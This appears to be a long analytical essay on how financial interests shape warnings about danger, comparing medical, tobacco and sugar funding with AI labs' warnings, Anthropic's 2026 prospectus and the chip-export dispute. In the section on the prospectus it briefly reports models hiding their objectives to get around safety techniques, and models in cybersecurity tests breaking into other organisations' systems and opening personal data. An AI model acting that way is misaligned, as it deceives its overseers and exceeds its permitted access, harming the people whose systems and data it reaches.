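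Trials also measure many outcomes, and a sponsor can emphasize whichever results are favorable. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure, it has about a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one of ten unrelated measures. Researchers are supposed to guard against this by naming their main outcome in advance. Swaroop Vedula and colleagues obtained internal company documents about the drug gabapentin and found that in eight of 12 published trials, the main outcome in the article differed from the one in the original plan.

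A sponsor can also choose which trials to publish. If a company runs 12 trials comparing its drug with an equally good one, its drug should win about six. If the company publishes those six and only two of the others, its drug will have won three quarters of the published trials.

Finally, sponsors can influence how a paper words its conclusions. In the Cochrane review, sponsored studies were 17% less likely than independent ones to have conclusions that agreed with their results. Wording matters even more in a review article, which has no new data to constrain it. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* follows the drafts of a review article that the tobacco company Philip Morris commissioned. An early draft treated smoke in the home after birth as a risk in its own right. After the company sent the author comments, the published version emphasized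 mothers' smoking during pregnancy and questioned the risk from smoke after birth. Selection can't explain this change, because the same person wrote both versions.

Warnings about AI are more like these review articles than like drug trials. No regulator tells a lab which danger to measure or which outcome to specify in advance, so little prevents money from affecting the question and the wording. The funding effect for AI might therefore be closer to what Barnes and Bero found than to the Cochrane figure, though nobody can infer its size from medicine.

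### Sponsors who point to a different danger

Tobacco companies funded research that drew attention away from smoking as a cause of lung cancer, and did so more deliberately than the food industry did with obesity. After studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to cancer, they set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 it had provided more than $130 million in support and funded work that led to nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Some went to studying other possible causes of lung disease, including keeping birds as pets. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that much of this research was good, but funding it let the industry tell juries how many universities it supported.

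The European Environment Agency lists four strategies that the tobacco industry used from the 1950s to the 1990s. It funded and published research that supported its position, suppressed or criticized research that didn't, tried to change the standards for scientific evidence, and took its own account of the risks directly to journalists and policymakers. Only the first strategy requires paying scientists, and those scientists can sincerely believe what they publish.

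The history of the sugar industry's research funding is more disputed. In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, an industry group, paid for its first project on heart disease, a literature review by nutrition researchers at Harvard. The review, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1967, blamed fat and cholesterol, played down the evidence against sugar, and did not disclose the foundation's funding. In *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research*, Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz (2016) found from the foundation's internal documents that it had set the review's objective, contributed articles and received drafts.

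The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer think this story gets the order of events wrong. According to CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), the Harvard group had just finished a study in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had funded that study and was dismayed by the result. The sugar industry heard about the findings later and then paid the researchers to review the literature and develop their ideas. By then the American Heart Association had told Americans to eat less saturated fat.

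Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018), in *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, replied that the Harvard researchers' existing beliefs were irrelevant. They objected that the review held the evidence against sugar to a stricter standard than the evidence against fat. Johns and Oppenheimer answered, in the same exchange, that reviews at the time usually reflected their authors' opinions, and that nobody had shown this one would have reached a different conclusion without the sugar industry's money.

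Johns and Oppenheimer make the stronger argument about where the belief came from. People who had just embarrassed one sponsor were probably not saying whatever the next sponsor wanted. But the money still gave their view more prominence, and readers couldn't allow for a payment they didn't know about. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* compares sponsorship to a megaphone for this reason.

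Prior belief does less to explain what the foundation did next. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies* (2017), by Kearns and colleagues, reports that in the 1970s the foundation stopped funding a project whose early data strengthened the case against sugar, and that it did not disclose those data. Tooth decay was a danger the sugar industry could hardly deny. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (2015), by Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, describes how the industry promoted research on ways to prevent decay other than eating less sugar, such as a vaccine, while the US government was planning a national program on tooth decay. A company can thus accept that a danger is real and still try to influence which remedies researchers study.

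### Sponsors who enlarge a danger

Tobacco and sugar companies wanted people to worry less about their products. Drug companies can have an interest in people worrying more about a disease, because they sell treatments and a broader definition of the disease means more patients. Moynihan and Henry (2006), in *The Fight against Disease Mongering*, use the term "disease mongering" for widening the boundaries of illness to sell treatments.

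*Selling sickness* (Moynihan, Heath and Henry, 2002) collected several examples, which Moynihan (2012) later summarized. A communications firm working for a drug company planned to make the public see irritable bowel syndrome as a "credible, common and concrete disease", to help sell a potentially very dangerous drug. Makers of bone-strengthening drugs promoted the risk of a future fracture as a disease in itself. Exaggerated figures for how many men had erectile dysfunction helped sell Viagra.

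These conditions are all real. Woloshin and Schwartz (2006), in *Giving Legs to Restless Legs*, examined news coverage of restless legs syndrome, an urge to move the legs that can ruin sleep, during a major awareness campaign. They point out that the symptoms disable some people, but many others have a mild version that hardly needs a doctor. A campaign can mislead people by describing the worst cases but including mild ones in its count. Critics of AI companies could check whether a company similarly illustrates a danger with its most frightening form and then quotes a figure that includes trivial incidents.

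These cases show that financial interests can lead companies to exaggerate a danger as well as hide one. That fits the view that each organization stresses whichever danger its product addresses. Because the cases were selected as examples, they don't show how often drug companies exaggerate.

The comparison is less useful for frontier labs, which can sell both a danger and its remedy. Criminals could use a model that finds software flaws to attack systems, but the systems' owners could use it first to fix them. A lab that sells such a model has a tobacco company's interest in playing down the harm its product can do, and also the Viagra maker's interest in emphasizing the problem its product treats. We can't tell from medical history alone which interest is stronger.

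### What disclosure does

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it, so that listeners can adjust for it. Doctors seem to adjust. Oostrom cites a 2012 study in which Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed internists summaries of imaginary drug trials and randomly varied what each summary said about funding. The doctors put less trust in trials that a drug company had supposedly paid for.

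It is hard to discount sponsored trials by the right amount. For the psychiatric drugs in Oostrom's data, a reader would have to reduce the advantage reported in a sponsored trial by about a third to match the unsponsored figure. Oostrom's rough calculation is that proper discounting would be associated with 10% fewer approvals of psychiatric drugs and 8 to 18% fewer prescriptions. But a flat discount would be unfair to any sponsor that published all its trials.

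Disclosing a financial stake can make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from somebody who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned more if the guess was accurate suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers who earned more if the guess was high suggested an average of $20.16 when the guesser didn't know about their incentive, and $24.16 when the guesser did.

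The guessers discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not enough. Their guesses were less accurate than when they knew nothing about the incentive, and the advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and may also feel that exaggeration is no longer wrong once the listener has been warned. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model of a biased expert, by contrast, an audience that knows the bias corrects for it exactly. Real listeners evidently don't, at least when strangers advise them about coins. The effect might be weaker for a lab or a charity, which has a reputation to protect and critics who can respond.

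Registering trials in advance seems to have worked better in medicine. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish a trial unless the researchers had registered it before it began, which made it harder to hide a disappointing result. Oostrom found that sponsorship affected reported results less after that change, and less in registered trials than in unregistered ones. Other clinical trial practices changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole improvement. An AI lab could do something similar by announcing which safety tests it will run on a model before running them, and then publishing every result.

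Abdalla and Abdalla want to go further and keep companies' money away from anyone who studies how their technology affects society. They concede that researchers often can't study a company's systems unless the company gives them access.

### Technology companies and universities

Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They also counted broader ties, such as a past internship or a company fellowship during a professor's doctorate. The table gives their results. The first two columns of figures exclude professors whose CVs had too little information to classify them.

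| Professors | Direct funding | Any financial tie | Direct funding as a share of everyone, including unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) | 29% |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) | 36% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) | 39% |

The 97% figure counts even an internship that someone did as a student 20 years ago. Direct funding is a better measure of a current financial stake, although it too covers a professor's whole career. The study could not determine whether 16 of the 49 ethics researchers had received direct funding, so the true share could be anywhere from 39% to 71%.

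The table also gives no sign that companies single out people who study ethics for funding. Among professors with known funding, those who had written about AI ethics were no more likely to have company money than AI researchers in general. Both groups were slightly more likely to have it than computer science professors as a whole, probably because technology companies are interested in AI. The study covers only four rich universities, as Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge.

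More important, Abdalla and Abdalla counted who received money, not what those people then said. A test like Barnes and Bero's would have compared papers by professors who had company funding with papers by those who didn't. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that the money has helped turn fairness into a mathematical problem, so that researchers ask whether a system treats groups equally and not whether anyone should build it. Funding could plausibly affect researchers' choice of question in this way, but computer scientists might well prefer mathematical problems anyway.

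Their best evidence of influence comes from internal Google documents that Reuters obtained in 2020. The documents showed that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research and to consult its policy and public relations staff before writing about certain topics. This resembles what happened with the drafts of the review on infant deaths, except that Google's scientists openly worked for the company.

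Abdalla and Abdalla explain that they chose tobacco for their comparison because academics who read early drafts couldn't see how funding might sway research, and mentioning tobacco provoked a gut reaction that made readers think harder. The comparison may also make readers too ready to assume bad faith. Abdalla and Abdalla can't prove that technology companies set out to influence academics, and they don't claim it. Historians know what tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced the companies to hand over internal papers. Mohamed Abdalla also has a financial tie by the study's own standard, since he once interned at Google and received funding from an institute that gets about a third of its money from industry.

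### Whether AI labs resemble tobacco companies

Dario Amodei has also compared AI with tobacco, but to defend his company's warnings. He told the CBS program 60 Minutes in November 2025 that AI companies that kept quiet could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew about dangers but didn't talk about them or prevent them. Kayser-Bril draws nearly the opposite lesson, treating talk of future catastrophe as the AI industry's improvement on the tobacco industry's methods.

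Unlike some AI companies, tobacco companies never announced that their product might kill everyone. In 1954 they ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million readers, in which they called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They had privately accepted the research linking smoking to cancer, according to Abdalla and Abdalla, but went on to cast doubt on it in public. In 2017, American cigarette makers finally advertised how many people smoking kills, because a federal court had ordered them to.

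That makes tobacco a poor model for the labs that warn of extinction. It is a better model for technology executives who have dismissed the danger, or for a trade group that calls it theoretical, but only if they privately know the danger is real, and no public evidence shows that they do.

The idea of a decoy doesn't fully fit AI labs either. A tobacco company that funded research on pet birds was blaming something it didn't sell, whereas a lab that warns about future AI is warning about something it intends to build. The closest tobacco equivalent would be a company that sold ordinary cigarettes while warning that future cigarettes could wipe out humanity. That warning would draw attention away from the lung cancer cigarettes already cause, but it would also put the company's own business at risk.

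Amodei's comparison is fair but limited, and it flatters Anthropic. His complaint about the cigarette companies had two parts, and talking about a danger answers only one of them. The comparison also applies to harms from models already on sale, where a lab has more private information and more to lose in court. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about the cigarettes people were already smoking, so a lab's internal records on its current products would be a better test of whether it is doing the same than its speeches about future products.

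## Equity: what AI labs tell the public and what they tell investors

Before a company can sell shares to the American public for the first time, it has to publish a prospectus that describes its business and lists its risk factors, meaning anything that could harm the investment. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, in a filing called Form S-1. Its leaders had already been warning the public about AI for years, so the filing shows how they describe the same danger to people deciding whether to invest.

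The line in Anthropic's prospectus that got the most attention said advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that no company in modern history had gone to such extremes. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) recounts that people who want to stop AI development read the line as a confession, while people who want to speed it up dismiss such talk as marketing.

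### Why the list of risks is so long

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, or 28%. SpaceX, which went public in June, used 38 pages out of more than 250, or at most 15%. Mills reports that Anthropic's risk factors came to 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta, which listed in 2012 as Facebook. But the length of the section may not reflect how catastrophic the risks are, since Quantinuum used 50,400 words and few people expect its quantum computers to threaten civilization.

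American law encourages companies to list many risks when they sell shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if its filing left out an important fact, and they don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them. A company that clearly described the risk has a much better defense. Describing one more risk takes a few hours of lawyers' time. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion. If an added paragraph lowered its chance of having to repay 1% of that by one in 10,000, the paragraph would be worth about $81,000.

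To try to discourage this, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, has since 2020 required companies to include a short summary if their risk factors run past 15 pages. Anthropic's are more than six times that long. Much of that space covers risks unrelated to catastrophe, including losing key staff, depending on a few large customers, local opposition to data centers, the company's dispute with the Pentagon and the hundreds of billions of dollars it has promised to spend on computing.

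Anthropic also had little choice about including the line about extinction. Its staff had said publicly that AI could kill everyone, and if the prospectus had left that risk out, anyone who later sued the company could have quoted them. So the length of the list and the presence of the warning are weak evidence of what Anthropic wanted investors to think, and the wording is better evidence.

### How the filing describes extinction

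Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, came to the opposite conclusion from most of the press about Anthropic's S-1 filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he writes that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays the danger down "quite a lot". On this reading, Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission but also wants to sound as normal as possible.

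ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's sentence about extinction in full. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and the concerns are about sufficiently advanced systems that people develop or run without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say in that sentence whether it agrees or how likely the outcome is. Yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. An investor who read only this sentence would not learn that Amodei was among the people concerned.

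Anthropic is blunter about dangers short of extinction. It tells investors that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". Anthropic also says that its most capable models could meaningfully help people who want to make chemical or biological weapons.

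Some of these admissions concern past events. Mills reports that four Anthropic models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals or trying to evade oversight. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility, so Anthropic had a legal reason to include the break-ins.

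Mowshowitz is therefore right about extinction, but the description doesn't fit the whole filing. The flat tone also has an innocent explanation. Before the filing came out, The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would translate talk of extinction into regulatory trouble, damage to its reputation and legal liability, because the law on risk factors rests on the assumption that the worst outcome is losing money. Anthropic largely did so, much as a drug company would when writing about patients' deaths. For example, it warns that if its models advance faster than its safety measures, the result could be "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm".

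OpenAI's prospectus would be the natural comparison, but it isn't public. The company filed confidentially in June, as American rules allow, and need not publish until 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports a September interview in which the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, saying that "everything happening with safety" made it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Weak investor demand may also have contributed. On December 1, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that OpenAI had cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had expected. Altman spoke before that cut, so he may not have known that demand would fall short.

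When OpenAI publishes its risk factors, they will help show how much of Anthropic's sentence about extinction reflects legal caution and how much reflects belief. OpenAI's lawyers have the same reasons for caution as Anthropic's, so if they write nearly the same sentence, the law probably explains most of it. If they leave extinction out, Anthropic's sentence will look more like a choice.

### Slowdown calls and stock market filings in June

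Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its filing. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, a report on how much of its AI development it now hands over to AI. The report is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Some headlines turned this into a call for a global pause, but Anthropic asked only for the option, which costs a company nothing until somebody uses it.

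*OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within the same two weeks, both labs published warnings that AI was advancing faster than regulators could follow, released their most powerful models yet and filed to go public. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by commentators at Fudan University in Shanghai, also draws attention to the timing.

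Timing alone is weak evidence, however, because labs publish warnings often enough that one could easily fall near a filing by chance. If a lab publishes a major warning about once a month, at random, the chance that at least one falls within a week of a given date is nearly 40%. Still, Anthropic can't have written a report full of unpublished internal data in three days, so it was presumably preparing the report and the filing at the same time, and someone may have seen that one would help the other.

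A reputation for dangerous products could also cost a lab sales. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Nothing indicates that the report prompted the order, but a company that describes its own models as dangerous makes such orders easier to justify.

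### What outsiders could check about Mythos

The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview raised the same question about a product. Anthropic had withheld the model from general release because it was good at finding software flaws, and Altman had called that fear-based marketing. Anthropic instead offered the model to selected organizations through a program called Glasswing. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) reports that on June 2, the day after announcing its draft filing, Anthropic said Glasswing would add about 150 organizations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare.

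These organizations could test Anthropic's claims about Mythos's skill by running the model on their own software. But the tests couldn't show whether a general release would have done serious harm, because that depended on what criminals would have done with the model and how fast defenders would have reacted. Everyone else had to rely on Anthropic, or on organizations that it had picked and that benefited from early access.

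Restricting Mythos also had commercial advantages. A power grid operator that spends months fixing its systems with the model may well become a paying customer, and exclusivity makes a product more desirable. But Anthropic gave up whatever it could have earned by selling the model to everyone else in the meantime. Without figures for both the gains and the lost sales, nobody outside the company can tell whether the restriction made or lost money.

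Anthropic did make one checkable prediction, saying in June that many other AI companies might have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months and might release them without similar safeguards. That period runs from December 2026 to June 2027. If such models come out and serious attacks increase, Anthropic's caution will look sensible. If attacks don't increase, the result will be harder to interpret, because the danger may have been exaggerated or Glasswing's members may have fixed the worst flaws in time.

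### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. The blogger paddo notes in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the first post, so he had evidently prepared the announcement with the newspaper.

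Researchers had left labs with similar warnings before. This time, senior people still at Anthropic agreed in public, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan that was "clearly on track". Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to paddo, the company's official statement was about having some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

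Coxon's post passed 110 million views within days. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger's reply came weeks before a listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and people widely saw the reply as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or calculated fear marketing. On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In paddo's view, Amodei gave up nothing by saying this. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

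Coxon's post would have been a strange way to market Anthropic, because it accused the company of recklessness and Anthropic's opponents quickly made use of it. David Sacks said that the listing "must be paused" until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. American law also limits what a company may say to promote its shares while it prepares to sell them, so a planned stunt could have brought trouble with the SEC. According to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, Anthropic's staff would be able to sell up to 10% of their shares at the listing, which was about ten weeks away. They would have lost money if the post had lowered the price.

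The reply also doesn't seem to have been a blunder that revealed something Anthropic wanted to hide, because Amodei had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Hubinger's estimate was familiar to anyone who had followed the company, though it was new to millions of other people.

A better explanation may be that labs that want to hire researchers who fear AI have trouble keeping them quiet about it, whatever their marketing departments or lawyers prefer. Semafor's business desk joked about this in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), which lists made-up risk factors for an AI lab. One is that the lab lets employees post freely on social media, and that they might leave if it stopped them from scaring everyone "on a random Tuesday".

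### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before the listing, people who share Anthropic's fears criticized the company. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit whose 2023 statement on extinction Amodei had signed, organized a new statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite the company's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to the center's newsletter. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

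One of them was Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. In a post that DMNews quotes, he says Anthropic's leaders warn in public that self-improving AI could cause extinction, but "in private" race to build it and boast to investors that it is their competitive advantage. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus partly supports him. As he reads it, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic tells investors that without it the company will lose to its rivals.

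But the prospectus is public. In it, Anthropic also warns that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and the June report told the public that the company was already handing development over to AI. Both audiences could therefore learn about the danger and the plan, though the two documents give them different weight.

| Subject | What Anthropic's people told the public | What Anthropic told investors in the prospectus |
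|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Hubinger: more than 10% likely within a decade | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns |
| Self-improving AI | The world should have the option to pause | It could outrun safety work; the business depends on it, by Mowshowitz's reading |
| Slowing down | Amodei: Anthropic will take as long as safety requires | Most of it has to be industry-wide, by Mowshowitz's reading |

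The last row matters most because it is about what Anthropic will do. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei, as he opened trading on November 19, said "unequivocally" that the company would pace its training and releases, taking as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. Mowshowitz found a commitment in the prospectus to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but no intention to do the rest of the pacing alone. If that is right, Amodei's promise in the speech was firm, but Anthropic made only a conditional one in the prospectus, the document investors are most likely to sue over. Huamani also cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping.

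Labs also talk to government officials, and what they say there is harder to check. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* alleges that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, talks about alignment in public but tells officials little more about existential risk than OpenAI's lobbyists do. Outsiders would need records of those meetings to verify this. Anthropic did warn California's governor in a 2024 letter that serious misuse of AI could occur within one to three years, but misuse is a different danger from losing control of AI, so the letter doesn't refute the allegation.

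### How investors reacted

Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares despite the warnings in the prospectus, though the warnings could have raised or lowered the price they paid.

On September 6, two days before Coxon's posts, bettors on Polymarket gave Anthropic about a 60% chance of being worth at least $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The company ended its first day below that, at $1.75 trillion by Huamani's figure or just over $1.3 trillion according to Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026). The lower figure matches the 13.4 billion shares in existence, and the higher one probably includes shares that the company has yet to issue.

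The warnings may have had nothing to do with that. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, investors were worried about how much debt was going into data centers, and Nvidia's chief executive had resigned in a scandal the week before the listing. On the day of the listing, the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Even the first day's trading can be read as strong or weak, since the shares closed 17% above the offering price but 13% below the price at which trading opened.

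None of this isolates the effect of a warning. To do that, a researcher would compare prices just before and just after the warning, then subtract the change in similar companies' prices over the same hours. Mowshowitz used a simple version of this method to estimate from prediction markets that Anthropic's value fell about 4% when its third-quarter revenue came out. Coxon's posts would be harder to study, because Hubinger, Altman and Amodei all made news within the next five days. The release of the prospectus would be harder still, because it contained the company's finances as well as its warnings, and Reuters had already reported the line about existential risk on September 29.

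There is also reason to expect talk of extinction to have little direct effect on share prices, because no investment pays out after extinction. Suppose an Anthropic share will be worth $200, and a supermarket share $100, if humanity survives. If an investor becomes convinced that there is a 10% chance of extinction, the expected values fall to $180 and $90. The Anthropic share is still worth twice as much, so the investor gains nothing by selling it to buy something else.

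A warning about AI risk would probably move a lab's share price either up, by making its models seem more capable, or down, by making strict regulation seem more likely. If both effects are large and roughly cancel out, a study of prices would find almost nothing, and people who believe either theory could keep believing it.

### Which view fits Anthropic

Anthropic's mildest description of the danger from AI is in its prospectus, the document that asks investors for money. This is evidence against the view that warnings of catastrophe attract investors, because if they did, one would expect Anthropic to talk about extinction most forcefully there. The evidence is not conclusive, since lawyers tone down almost everything in a prospectus and investors had already heard the stronger version in public.

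The view that money rewards playing down danger explains the mild wording and the gap between Amodei's speech and the prospectus on slowing down. It doesn't explain why Hubinger could put a number on the risk of extinction during preparations for a record share sale, or why Amodei then sided with the researcher who had just quit. The view that belief in the danger came first easily explains both. In *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, White quotes a commentary that makes the same point, that Anthropic's safety justifications work because the company doesn't regard them as justifications.

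Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk and its potential are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, since the company courts business customers by stressing safety. That fits the view that each organization stresses the danger its product is meant to address. However, the payoff model also predicted that a lab would keep quiet about harms from models it already sells, and Anthropic's prospectus describes many such harms. The law required Anthropic to include them, so speeches and advertisements are a better test of that prediction.

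Belief seems the best explanation of why Anthropic's people warn at all, and money is a plausible explanation of how the company words the warning for buyers. Belief explains less well why they keep building. Coxon wrote that Anthropic understands the stakes but thinks nobody else will act responsibly, so it must get there first. Building has also been extremely profitable. According to Huamani, Amodei's fortune rose from just over $14 billion before the listing to $22.7 billion that afternoon. The founders have voluntarily pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but a fifth of $22.7 billion is about $4.5 billion.

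The lock-ups on Anthropic's shares expire in stages this winter, starting on December 15, which will allow a cleaner test of whether financial stakes shape warnings than anything in 2026. People who warn only because they are afraid have no reason to warn more or less around those dates. But people with shares to sell have a reason to warn more just beforehand if warnings help the share price, or to wait until they have sold if warnings hurt it.

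## Compute: chip makers, cloud companies and the labs that buy from them

Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about American limits on chip exports to China, and each company's position is good for its own business. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, wants to sell more of them in China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued since 2023 that the limits backfire. Anthropic sells nothing in China and competes with Chinese labs that want those chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for keeping or tightening the limits.

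### Huang and Amodei on selling chips to China

The United States first banned sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed slower chips that fell within the limits, and much of the dispute since has been about which of these it may sell.

| Date | Change in US rules | Huang or Nvidia | Amodei or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | October: ban extended to the slower chips | May: China will build its own chips if it can't buy American ones | July: asks the Senate to secure the supply of chips |
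| January 2025 | Limits on exports to most of the world | The limits will weaken America's lead | After the success of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, controls matter even more |
| April to May 2025 | License required for the H20, Nvidia's newest chip for China; global limits dropped | The controls are a failure | Asks for more money to catch smugglers |
| July to December 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, then sales of the stronger H200 | November: China will win the AI race | January 2026: compares the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea |
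| Late 2026 | Senators of both parties demand stricter enforcement | December: the world's AI should run on American technology | November: "holding the line on export controls" |

China supplied 21% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2023 and 13% two years later. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He kept opposing US export limits as the sales disappeared, as one would expect from the head of a company that hoped to regain the market.

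The payoff model was partly wrong. It predicted that a chip seller would keep quiet about China while export limits were undecided, because fear of China would lead to bans. Huang instead warned that China would win, and used the warning to argue for lighter regulation and for keeping the world's developers on American technology. The model tied each danger to one policy, but people can use the same danger to argue for opposite policies.

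The model was more accurate in predicting that a chip seller would warn countries against depending on foreign AI. Huang told a summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country should produce its own intelligence. Yet *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), written for the Senate Banking Committee, gives as its first principle that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. The two messages are easier to reconcile if countries build their own AI on Nvidia chips.

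Huang has also played down the danger of AI itself. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and accused him of thinking AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic denied. On a podcast in January 2026 he said respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world, partly because frightened people won't invest in making AI safer. He added that executives who ask governments for regulation have a conflict of interest. That is true, but Huang also has one when he asks a government to let Nvidia export more chips.

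Amodei's position has cost Anthropic revenue. In September 2025 the company stopped serving Chinese-controlled businesses, and Amodei later put the loss at several hundred million dollars. In November Nvidia, an important supplier, agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Amodei risked annoying it two months later by making the comparison with North Korea. Both the loss and the risk are small compared with what Anthropic might gain if its Chinese rivals fell behind. But Amodei had already raised the security of the chip supply in July 2023, when Anthropic had little revenue and Chinese labs were not yet serious competitors, which is better evidence that he is sincere.

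### What each side got right

In spring 2025, Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bellies and among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales". On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Anthropic had a commercial reason to talk about smuggling, but smuggling was also real. Huang's statement doesn't show how many chips reached China that way.

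Huang made his admission when denial had become risky. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing him of spending years "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk". In his written statement, Huang says he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. He now describes export compliance as essential to national security and says the government sets policy. He doesn't repeat his claim that the controls have failed. He also doesn't mention losing control of AI, but the hearing was about exports, so that omission means little.

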